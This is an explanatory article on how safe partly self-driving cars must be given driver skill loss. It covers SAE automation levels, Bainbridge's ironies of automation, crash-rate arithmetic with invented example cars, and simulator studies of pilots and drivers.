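# Driver skill loss and how safe self-driving cars must be

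## Levels of driving automation and two meanings of acceptance

Driving automation is hardware and software that does part or all of the driving for long stretches of a trip. Some systems keep a car in its lane while the driver watches the road, and others drive taxis with nobody at the wheel. Systems between these two do most of the driving, and a person takes over when they cannot continue.

Suppose a car drives 99 of every 100 miles and its owner must drive the other one. An owner who covers 12,000 miles a year would then drive 120 of them, and these would tend to be difficult, because the car hands over control in conditions it can't handle. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The more a machine does, the less practice people get for when they must take over. This raises the question of how good such a car must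 be before people rely on it.

When a car's automation can't handle a situation, the car may ask its owner to take over, make a mistake without warning, or pull over and stop. Engineers classify driving automation largely by who has to deal with these situations.

### Who must notice a failure and who must respond

The usual classification comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that could drive anywhere a person could, which does not yet exist). The argument about human backups depends on the differences between Levels 2, 3 and 4, which can be distinguished by who has to notice when something goes wrong and who has to respond.

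At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but it can recognise only some of the objects and events on the road. The driver must therefore watch all the time and act without waiting for an alert. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that a person who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, and checks its own performance. When it detects a fault or is about to leave those conditions, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. It must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. The person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must stay awake and able to notice the request. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm,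 which people notice without listening for it. The driver must also react to a mechanical fault that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre dragging the car to one side.

At Level 4, driverless operation, the car has to do both, again within set conditions. Anyone inside is a passenger and may sleep. When the car cannot continue, it brings itself to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, perhaps on the hard shoulder or in its own lane. A Level 4 motorway system may still invite the passenger to take the wheel at the last exit, but if the passenger doesn't respond, the car stops by itself.

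The human fallback is the person the design relies on to take control when the automation fails or reaches its limits. Levels 2 and 3 have one, but Level 4 does not. Some Level 3 cars can stop safely on their own in some situations, such as when there is an empty shoulder beside them. They are still Level 3 because they cannot do this every time, and if the driver ignores the takeover request, the car may stop in the traffic lane as a last resort.

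In the example, the owner of a Level 2 car must supervise it for all 100 miles, even when it seems to be driving itself. The owner of a Level 3 car must be ready to take over for 99 miles and drives the remaining one. If a Level 4 car can't manage the last mile, the worst that should happen is that it stops and the owner arrives late.

A takeover request helps only with problems that the car detects. In a silent failure, the car makes an error without warning while its display still shows the system as working. For example, it might misread a faded lane line and steer towards a barrier. The SAE standard has no term for this. Its definition of "system failure" even excludes temporary lapses by a Level 2 system that stem from the limits of its design, because handling them is already the driver's job. The driver is therefore responsible for catching silent failures at Level 2, however well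 or badly they do it. At Level 3 nobody has that job, because the car has not detected the error and the manufacturer has told the person in the seat that they don't need to watch the road. The same is true at Level 4, where there may be nobody in the seat.

The level numbers describe how driving is divided between the system and its user, and do not measure safety. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they intend the system and its user to do, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts under the standard as the person ready to take over.

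*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article by researchers who study how people work with automation in aviation and the military, criticises the gap between the roles people are assigned and how they actually behave. It argues that designers automate whatever the technology can handle and leave the rest to the human, without asking whether a human can do it. The article opens with Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla responded that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention to the road. That response is consistent with Level 2, which makes the driver responsible for watching the road, but it leaves open whether drivers can do so for hours on end.

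### Which kinds are common in 2026

| Kind of automation | Who must notice | Who must respond | Example | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial (Level 2) | Driver | Driver | General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise | Widely on sale |
| Conditional (Level 3) | Car, apart from obvious mechanical faults | Person in the driver's seat | BMW's Personal Pilot L3 | Very rare |
| Driverless (Level 4) | Car | Car | Waymo's robotaxis | Taxi service in some cities |

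Ordinary car buyers mostly encounter partial automation. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes Level 2 systems as widely available and Level 3 vehicles as very rare. Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026) suggests there is a mass market in China too, although "smart driving" is a trade label that does not match any one level.

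Carmakers offered conditional automation in a few luxury cars and then dropped it. BMW began offering Personal Pilot L3 in its 7 Series in March 2024. It cost an extra 6,000 euros and let drivers do other things at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated lanes, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. The only competitor on sale was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which gave drivers 10 seconds to resume control after a takeover request, according to EVMagz. Both companies decided to drop these systems from their 2026 models because the technology is expensive and drivers can use it in only a few situations, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

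Mercedes-Benz replaced Drive Pilot with what it calls a "Level 2++" system. SAE International rejects fractional and qualified levels because they blur who is responsible. The driver must still watch the road, so the system is Level 2.

Level 3 may yet return at higher speeds. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes-Benz is developing a later version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). In China, BYD has a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and aims to have its system ready by 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). The higher speeds matter for the human fallback because in 10 seconds a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 330 metres at 120 km/h.

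Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, is the standard example of driverless operation. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS estimates that Waymo's cars have 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

Most people who use driving automation now either supervise it constantly or, in a few cities, ride as passengers. Much of the debate about takeovers centres on drivers who may look away but must take over when prompted. For now, such drivers are rare outside test programmes and a small number of expensive cars.

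### Two meanings of "accepted"

Calling a risk "accepted" can mean that people tolerate it, or that it is right or lawful to allow it. Whether people tolerate a risk is a factual question, which researchers can study by asking them, tracking what they buy, and observing how they react after a crash. Deciding whether the risk should be allowed requires an argument about what is right, while its legality depends on rules made by someone with authority.

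Either kind of acceptance can easily exist without the other. Level 3 driving was lawful on German motorways, but few customers wanted to pay for it. Price and limited usefulness explain the low demand better than fear does, so it is weak evidence of public distrust. Conversely, people tolerate a great many deaths from ordinary driving, though no one has shown that the number is acceptable. Law and ethics can also conflict, since a regulator may permit a car that it should have kept off the road or forbid one that would have saved lives.

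The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted international rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require a manufacturer to build a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting on its cars after they go into service (UN News, 2026). The January draft used the fuller phrase "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). That is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk,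 drowsy or distracted.

ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US as supporters of the framework. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China has also published its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. Both sets of rules cover systems that perform the whole driving task, so they exclude partial automation, the kind most widely on sale.

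### One scale of crashes per mile

"Near-perfect" and "better than average" are safety demands on the same scale, crashes per mile. A comparison can count crashes of any severity, from dented bumpers to deaths, as long as it uses the same measure for both sides.

Official US death figures give the scale a reference point. In the latest figures, for January to June 2026, an estimated 16,750 people died on US roads, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from NHTSA, the national road safety regulator. For all of 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths and a rate of 1.10. For 2024, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026)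 gives 39,254 deaths and a rate of 1.19.

The full-year 2025 rate of 1.10 is the safer benchmark. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, so comparing the early 2026 rate of 1.02 with the full-year rate would exaggerate the improvement.

A rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about 100 deaths a day across the country, or one death in roughly 91 million miles. Somebody who drove 12,000 miles a year would need more than 7,500 years to cover that distance. Human drivers make mistakes constantly, but very few of those mistakes kill anyone, so the average driver is a harder standard to beat than one might expect from the daily death toll.

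A car is better than average if its death rate is at all below the human rate, and near-perfect if its rate is far below. No official figure defines near-perfect, but one-hundredth of the human rate can serve as an illustration. That would be 0.011 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in about 9 billion miles. If cars only 10% safer than people had driven every mile that Americans drove in 2025, about 33,000 people would still have died, compared with under 400 at one-hundredth of the human rate.

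This scale should measure the residual failure rate, which is how often harm still occurs per mile after every safeguard has acted. In a driverless car, that rate depends on the car and its technical backups, while in a car with a human fallback it depends on the car and the person together. A Level 2 car that makes frequent mistakes could still have a low rate with an alert driver who corrects them, and a high rate with a driver who has stopped watching the road. We therefore can't say how good such a car must be without knowing something about its driver.

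People who doubt that human drivers can be a dependable backup argue that a self-driving car must be near-perfect before people rely on it. In their view, someone who seldom drives loses skill and stops paying attention, and so can't be depended on to take over when the car fails.

Some people hold that a self-driving car need only be safer than the average human driver. They argue that each mile such a car drives in place of a person lowers the expected number of people hurt, and that waiting for a better car exposes people to greater risk in the meantime.

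## Why a driver who rarely drives may be a poor backup

Doubts about human backups predate self-driving cars. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often saw human operators as unreliable and tried to remove them from the system, but operators still had to check that the automation was working and take over when it wasn't. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

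### Bainbridge on taking over and keeping watch

Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly from one setting to another with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. An operator who was once an expert but has since only watched the automation may therefore handle the controls like a novice. If the output starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was too strong. A driver who takes the wheel on a wet bend and feels the car slide could be in much the same position.

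Knowledge fades as well. People recall quickly what they use often, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Whoever takes over also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act immediately has to make decisions with very little information.

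Bainbridge called the job of keeping watch impossible. Studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, had found that even highly motivated people can't usefully watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes tried to hold operators' attention by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

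Lack of practice matters most when the operator takes over, because by then something has usually gone wrong and the job requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on training.

The paper draws together other people's studies and does not test the whole chain in one experiment, but one link has direct support. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) reports Wickens and Kessel's finding that people detected a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored automation. Strauch, who had retired from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, considered the problems Bainbridge described unsolved and just as relevant to automated road vehicles.

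### From the control room to the car

In *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016), Casner, Hutchins and Norman applied this reasoning to cars. They warned that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security, and that people are bad at staying alert and aware of their surroundings when nothing requires their help. Don Norman, a cognitive scientist known for his work on design, wrote in a 2016 note on the paper that it was "very misguided" to require drivers to be ready to take over. He estimated that a driver needs at least 10 seconds to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is. This estimate applies to a puzzling fault. A driver who is already watching the road and sees brake lights ahead can respond much sooner.

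Most of the evidence behind these warnings came from aviation, and cars differ from aircraft in ways that make the problem worse. An airliner at cruising altitude may have several minutes before it hits anything, and its pilots practise emergencies in simulators, often every six months. A driver may have a second or two and has usually had no training since passing the driving test. Aviation cases can also be misread. The 2016 paper described the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 as a fight between crew and automation, but Norman withdrew that account after a safety expert pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly at an air show. The paper's argument about vigilance did not rest on that case.

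Norman long held that automation is most dangerous when it can do most of a job but not all of it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, described a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it reached the limit of what it could correct. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman argued that designers should make such automation either less or more intelligent. He blamed the lack of feedback rather than automation itself, because a human co-pilot flying by hand would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more.

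In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), a column on human-computer interaction, Norman argued that partial automation takes over when driving is easy and stops working when it gets hard, usually without warning. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), he argued that full automation would solve the problem and that the danger lay in the transition to it. He still expected fewer accidents and injuries during that transition than with manual driving, though the crashes that did occur would be larger.

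### The argument in five steps

People who demand a near-perfect car can build their case from these ideas:

1. The car does most of the driving.
2. People who seldom drive lose skill, and people with little to do stop paying attention.
3. The car needs its driver mainly in hard cases.
4. Takeovers therefore often go badly.
5. The car must therefore be near-perfect before people rely on it.

To establish premise 1, researchers need mileage records that show how much owners still drive by hand, and on which roads. Individual cases show only that some owners rely heavily on automation. NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) describes Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old in Colorado who barely touches the steering wheel or pedals of her Tesla. She has also driven the winding road to her house for more than 50 years, so she may still have the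 stored skill that Bainbridge thought later generations would lack. An owner who uses automation only on motorways, by contrast, still practises in town every day.

Premise 2 combines a claim about skill with a claim about attention. These need separate tests, because a driver with 20 years of practice may be looking at a phone while a learner may be watching the road intently. For skill, researchers would have to show that drivers get worse at particular manoeuvres after months of automated driving, and rule out age as the cause. For attention, they would have to show that drivers check the road less as the car becomes more reliable. The half-hour limit isn't enough to show this, because a road gives people more to look at than a dial that hardly moves.

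Premise 3 requires records of when takeovers happen and how difficult those situations are for people who are already driving. Some takeovers are easy. Norman's 2005 column mentions cruise control that switched off below a certain speed, even though he thought it could easily have handled slow traffic. He suspected the carmakers' lawyers were the reason. A handover at a planned motorway exit may be just as easy.

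The key quantity for premise 4 is the miss rate, the share of the car's failures that the human fallback does not catch in time. Norman cites a United Airlines study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated while landing in a simulator. In 25% of cases, the first officer, a professional sitting at the controls, did not take over in time and the aircraft hit the simulated ground. However, the first officers were watching a colleague rather than a machine. The study found that they were very reluctant to take control from a captain, whereas drivers have no such deference towards a car.

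Researchers can stage failures in cars too. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment on partial automation in which the car silently followed a path towards a possible side collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial. The researchers told participants beforehand that the system might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene. Such a test can produce a miss rate, but it probably underestimates the rate in ordinary driving. Participants who are warned and meet a failure on every drive have good reason to watch, unlike an owner whose car last made a serious mistake 10,000 miles ago.

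### How a more reliable car can crash more often

The step from bad takeovers to a near-perfect car depends on how often the car fails as well as on how often the driver misses a failure. If every missed failure causes a crash, then:

**added crashes per mile = car failures per mile × miss rate**

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) uses this product to analyse test cars with a human supervisor on board, and suggests that a similar approach could work for cars on sale. It also points out that the two factors are linked, because supervising a car gets harder as its failures become rarer. If a car errs every few minutes, its supervisor expects the next mistake and watches for it.

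Three invented cars show what this link can do.

| Invented car | Miles between failures | Failures per million miles | Miss rate | Added crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Car B | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| Car C | 1,000,000 | 1 | All | 1 |

Car B fails a tenth as often as Car A but crashes five times as often, because its driver is 50 times as likely to miss a failure. Car C crashes no more often than Car A, even though its driver catches practically no failures.

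Human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), which takes the figure from the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). By this measure, Car B is somewhat worse than human drivers, and Cars A and C are about four times as safe.

The miss rates in the table are made up, so they show that greater reliability can increase crashes, not that it has in any real car. Crashes increase only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Car B fails a tenth as often as Car A, so the two would have the same crash rate if Car B's driver missed 1 failure in 100. If the driver missed 1 in 200, Car B would have half Car A's crash rate.

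The miss rate can rise even if drivers aren't getting worse. Suppose another invented car has 1,000 failures per million miles. Of these, 990 are easy to catch, and the driver misses 1 in 10,000 of them. The other 10 are hard, and the driver misses 1 in 10. That gives about 1.1 crashes per million miles and a miss rate of roughly 1 in 900. If engineers then fix all the easy failures, the miss rate rises to 1 in 10, though the driver is exactly as skilled and attentive as before. Crashes still fall slightly, to 1 per million miles. For crashes to rise, drivers must become worse at catching the failures that remain. The argument therefore depends heavily on the evidence for premise 2, because premise 3 is not enough by itself.

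Guy Mangiamele, director of the vehicle-testing firm AMCI Testing, said of Tesla's supervised system, which is now on sale, that it might take 500 or 1,000 miles but it would eventually get something wrong, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026). He was speaking loosely, and many such errors would be harmless. But if a car made one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, its driver could miss no more than 1 in 250 of those errors without exceeding the human benchmark. With a dangerous error every 500 miles, the limit would be 1 in 500.

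The formula also leaves out some crashes. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's system for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026. Carscoops reports that he had bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing that the system was on. The formula doesn't count this crash because the automation wasn't driving and so hadn't failed, but Shanahan's habit of relying on it appears to have contributed.

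It also omits crashes on the miles that people still drive by hand, where lost skill could cause harm even if the automation never failed. Suppose an owner drives 1 mile in 100 by hand and, because of lack of practice and difficult conditions, crashes ten times as often as the average driver on those miles. The owner would have 40 crashes per million miles driven by hand, but these would add only 0.4 crashes per million miles travelled overall. Automation failures that the driver misses could easily matter more than crashes during manual driving, since a supervised car can fail on any of the other 99 miles.

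### When the driver misses everything

At worst, the driver misses every failure, so every dangerous failure causes a crash. To match a human rate of 4 crashes per million miles, the car would then have to average about 250,000 miles between dangerous failures. At 12,000 miles a year, that is one in roughly 21 years.

This target is demanding: it is 250 times the distance between failures in Car A, and one owner's trouble-free year would be little evidence that a car had met it. But it is well short of perfection. If near-perfect means, for illustration, one-hundredth of the human rate, a near-perfect car would have to go 25 million miles between such failures. Car C goes only 1 million miles, yet it still beats the human benchmark with a driver who is useless as a backup.

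The true requirement is somewhat stricter than 250,000 miles, because the human figure counts every police-reported crash, including those somebody else caused, and other people will hit automated cars too. If others caused half of the human total, for example, and hit automated cars just as often, the car's own failures could cause no more than 2 crashes per million miles, or one in 500,000 miles. That is double the 250,000-mile target but only one-fiftieth of the near-perfect one.

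The limit on the miss rate also explains why the danger could peak in the middle, as Norman argued. Car B's driver already misses 1 failure in 20, so the miss rate can grow at most twentyfold. A car with fewer than 5 failures per million miles must therefore crash less often than Car B, even if its driver misses every one.

Therefore, even if premises 1 to 4 are true, they don't establish premise 5. With the worst possible backup, the car only has to be as safe by itself as a human driver. Requiring it to be far safer takes a further reason, such as the view that people should face less risk from machines than from one another.

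### Perfect the car, keep the driver engaged, or stop relying on the driver

If drivers are poor backups, one option for carmakers and regulators is to try to make the car fail so rarely that the driver hardly matters. Bainbridge came close to this position for failures that unfold within seconds. She wrote that engineers need a reliable automatic response to such failures whatever it costs, and that if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Reaching that reliability is difficult for carmakers because a company that improves Car A step by step, with customers supervising it on public roads, may have to pass through Car B before it reaches Car C.

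Another response is to keep the driver engaged, which lowers the miss rate. If Car B's driver missed 1 failure in 100 instead of 1 in 20, the car would have 1 crash per million miles. With an inattentive driver, the car would have to become 100 times as reliable to achieve the same result. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practice in simulators. Casner and Hutchins discussed minimum training standards for people who drive partially automated cars in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019). In his 2014 talk, Norman proposed "collaboration, not supervision", in which the driver would keep deciding where to turn and how fast to go while the car handled the precise steering and braking.

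Norman's proposal seems more likely to keep drivers attentive than to keep their skills up. A driver who chooses the route and speed has a reason to watch the road, but gets no practice at braking hard or correcting a skid. Bainbridge thought people could learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic simulator, which few car owners will use. She also warned against making the automation fail on purpose to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

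The remaining option is to give the car a technical backup instead of relying on the driver. Bainbridge wrote that where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Unlike an aircraft in mid-air, a car can usually stop somewhere, as Level 4 cars must when they can't continue. Such a car doesn't have to be near-perfect at driving. Suppose it meets a situation it can't handle every 1,000 miles and stops safely in all but 1 in 1,000 of those cases. It then has 1 crash per million miles, the same as Car A, without needing a driver.

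However, stopping does not prevent crashes caused by silent failures. A car without a driver can match the human benchmark only if silent failures and unsuccessful stops together cause no more than about one crash in 250,000 miles.

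## Loss of driving skill

The case for a near-perfect car depends on the claim that people who seldom drive get worse at driving. Most of the evidence for this comes from airline pilots, who have worked with autopilots for decades. Researchers have tested drivers too, but mostly over hours or days rather than years.

### Three skills that may fade at different speeds

Driving skill has at least three parts. Vehicle control means working the steering, brakes and accelerator smoothly, including knowing how hard to brake on a wet road. Hazard perception means recognising danger in time to act, such as seeing a ball roll out between parked cars and expecting a child to follow. Judgement covers decisions like how much space to leave, whether to overtake, and whether to set off in fog.

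The parts of driving skill may fade at different rates. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research showing that unused skills decay faster when they depend on thinking or accuracy than when they are mainly physical. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar pattern in flying. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls surprisingly well if they had learned this skill well to begin with, but their memory for procedures, their sense of where the aircraft was and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

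If driving works the same way, an owner who hasn't steered for months might still hold a lane easily but be slow to work out what to do at a confusing junction. The comparison is loose, because a pilot flying on instruments reads dials and follows procedures, while a driver mostly watches other people.

The kind of automation also affects which skills go unused. Someone who properly supervises a Level 2 car gets no practice at steering, but still watches the traffic and can practise spotting hazards. A Level 3 driver who watches films on the motorway practises neither skill.

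People can drive badly after using automation without having lost any skill. A driver who used to park well but can't after two years of letting the car do it has skill decay, which practice could reverse. A driver who follows too closely for ten minutes after an automated motorway drive shows only a short after-effect, which may wear off by itself. A driver who learned to drive in a car that always parked itself may never have known how to park, and would then need teaching.

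### What pilots keep and what they lose

Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew with the autopilot on, then by hand with a display showing them which way to steer, and finally by hand without that display. Only 2 of the 16 said they even sometimes practised without any of these aids.

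The pilots still flew reasonably well by hand. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases without the aids and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at the mental work. When the researchers took away the navigation computer, only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they had lost track of where they were and what came next.

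The researchers also made instruments fail without triggering the usual alerts. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters were working. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that people keep such skills by paying attention to what the automation does, but a correlation among 16 people in one session can't establish it.

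*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested how accurately 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using instruments that show how far the aircraft is from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, kept to the path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

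A smaller study gives an idea of the size of the difference. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared these two groups:

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Average total flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
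| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Outside licensing limits on the approach | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had more than four times as many flying hours as the first officers but were more likely to go outside the limits. Practice may not explain the whole gap, because the captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on decisions, while the first officers' sessions had included manual flying. *Flying the Needles* partly addresses this problem by testing captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets.

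The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as a needle reaching the end of its scale, so they could have missed a pilot flying less precisely than before. Haslbeck and colleagues measured small deviations as well. The pilots in the Casner study were also volunteers, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues selected pilots at random because they expected skilled pilots to be keener to take part.

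Pilots' hand-flying skills therefore seem to weaken rather than disappear. The evidence that mental skills decay is weaker than the error counts suggest, because Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated the old way and relied on pilots' own reports that they had once learned these skills thoroughly. None of the studies provides a miss rate for drivers, since a pilot can stray outside a licensing limit and still land safely.

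### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its airspeed readings had been faulty for about a minute at most, probably because ice crystals blocked the probes, and the autopilot had disconnected at cruising altitude while the captain was resting. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute the aircraft left the range of speeds and angles at which it could fly normally. It then stalled, as its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall.

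French investigators found that neither co-pilot had received in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings at that altitude. In 2011 they called for mandatory training in high-altitude manual flying, The Independent reported. They also found causes unrelated to practice. The cockpit had no clear display showing that the speed measurements disagreed, and the crew were so startled that their cooperation broke down.

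The crash is often given as an example of lost flying skill, including by Haslbeck and colleagues, but the gap in the co-pilots' training is better documented than any decline in their abilities. They could not have lost a skill they were never taught. There is some support for the skill-loss explanation, since an internal Air France review had found that the flying abilities of some long-haul pilots were poor.

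Failing to understand what was happening seems at least as important as clumsy handling. Casner and colleagues staged a similar fault by blocking the simulator's airspeed system. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times before dealing with the problem. They knew they were in an experiment and had no passengers, so a real crew would probably find it harder.

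In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight AF447. The court held that the companies could have prevented the crash by acting sooner on known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. The ruling overturned a 2023 acquittal, and further legal proceedings are expected, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The ruling concerns the companies' duties to their passengers and crews, and doesn't settle whether these pilots had once flown better.

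Car owners are like those co-pilots in one respect. Most have never practised taking over a car that is already sliding or drifting out of its lane at motorway speed, so they will probably first attempt it in a real emergency.

### How people drive after the automation goes off

Miller (2018), in *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, had 48 people from the Seattle area make eight simulator drives on three days within a week. For 30 of them, the car kept itself in its lane during the middle four drives, about 80 minutes in total, and they steered during the rest. The other 18 drove by hand throughout. Once Miller took the system away, the first group wandered more within the lane than they had at the start. They also had a shorter time to collision with the vehicle ahead than the people who had always driven by hand. Drivers who trusted the system most got worse the most,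 though they tended to have riskier driving habits anyway.

These drivers had probably got used to the lane-keeping help and not yet adjusted to its absence, since eighty minutes of it can't plausibly erase years of practice at steering. They were also doing distracting tasks on a screen during most of the drives, which would make the absence of help affect them more.

Automation can also change how closely people follow other cars. *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) built on a German simulator experiment in which 19 people rode for 33 km in an automated convoy, 8 metres behind the car in front at 100 km/h. When they drove by hand afterwards, they kept an average gap of 2.1 seconds (about 58 metres at that speed), down from 2.7 seconds (about 75 metres) before the convoy. A comparison group that drove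 by hand throughout showed no such drop. The convoy drivers returned to their earlier gap after about 10 km (roughly six minutes), so this was an after-effect rather than skill decay. Their steering also became less steady, but so did the comparison group's, so automation probably wasn't the reason.

Louw and colleagues analysed 28 drivers in a simulator in Leeds. While the automated car followed another vehicle, some drivers could watch the road, as at Level 2, and others played a game on a screen, as at Level 3. When driving manually afterwards, both groups followed more closely than they had at the start, and the change was larger if the automated car had kept a gap of 0.5 seconds rather than 1.5 seconds. This suggests that the car's behaviour had changed what felt normal to them, but it is puzzling that the game players changed about as much as the drivers who could watch the road. Everyone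 used automation, so some of the overall change may have come from getting used to the simulator.

In *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation*, a US simulator study, people drove four sessions with a form of adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance, both or neither. Those who used the assistance directed more of their attention to the road ahead, and getting used to it did not impair their response to unexpected emergencies. This is evidence against the idea that any assistance makes drivers worse. It doesn't contradict Miller's result, though, because the researchers tested drivers while they had access to the technology, not after taking it away. The systems were also Level 1, which leaves the driver more to do than Level 2.

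Detecting skill decay would require testing manual driving before and after months of Level 2 use, which neither Miller nor Louw and colleagues did. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, write that research on how drivers adapt in real-world conditions remains limited. They mention a month-long study of a collision-avoidance system, but it found that drivers got better at understanding and responding to the system, which doesn't show whether their manual driving skills declined.

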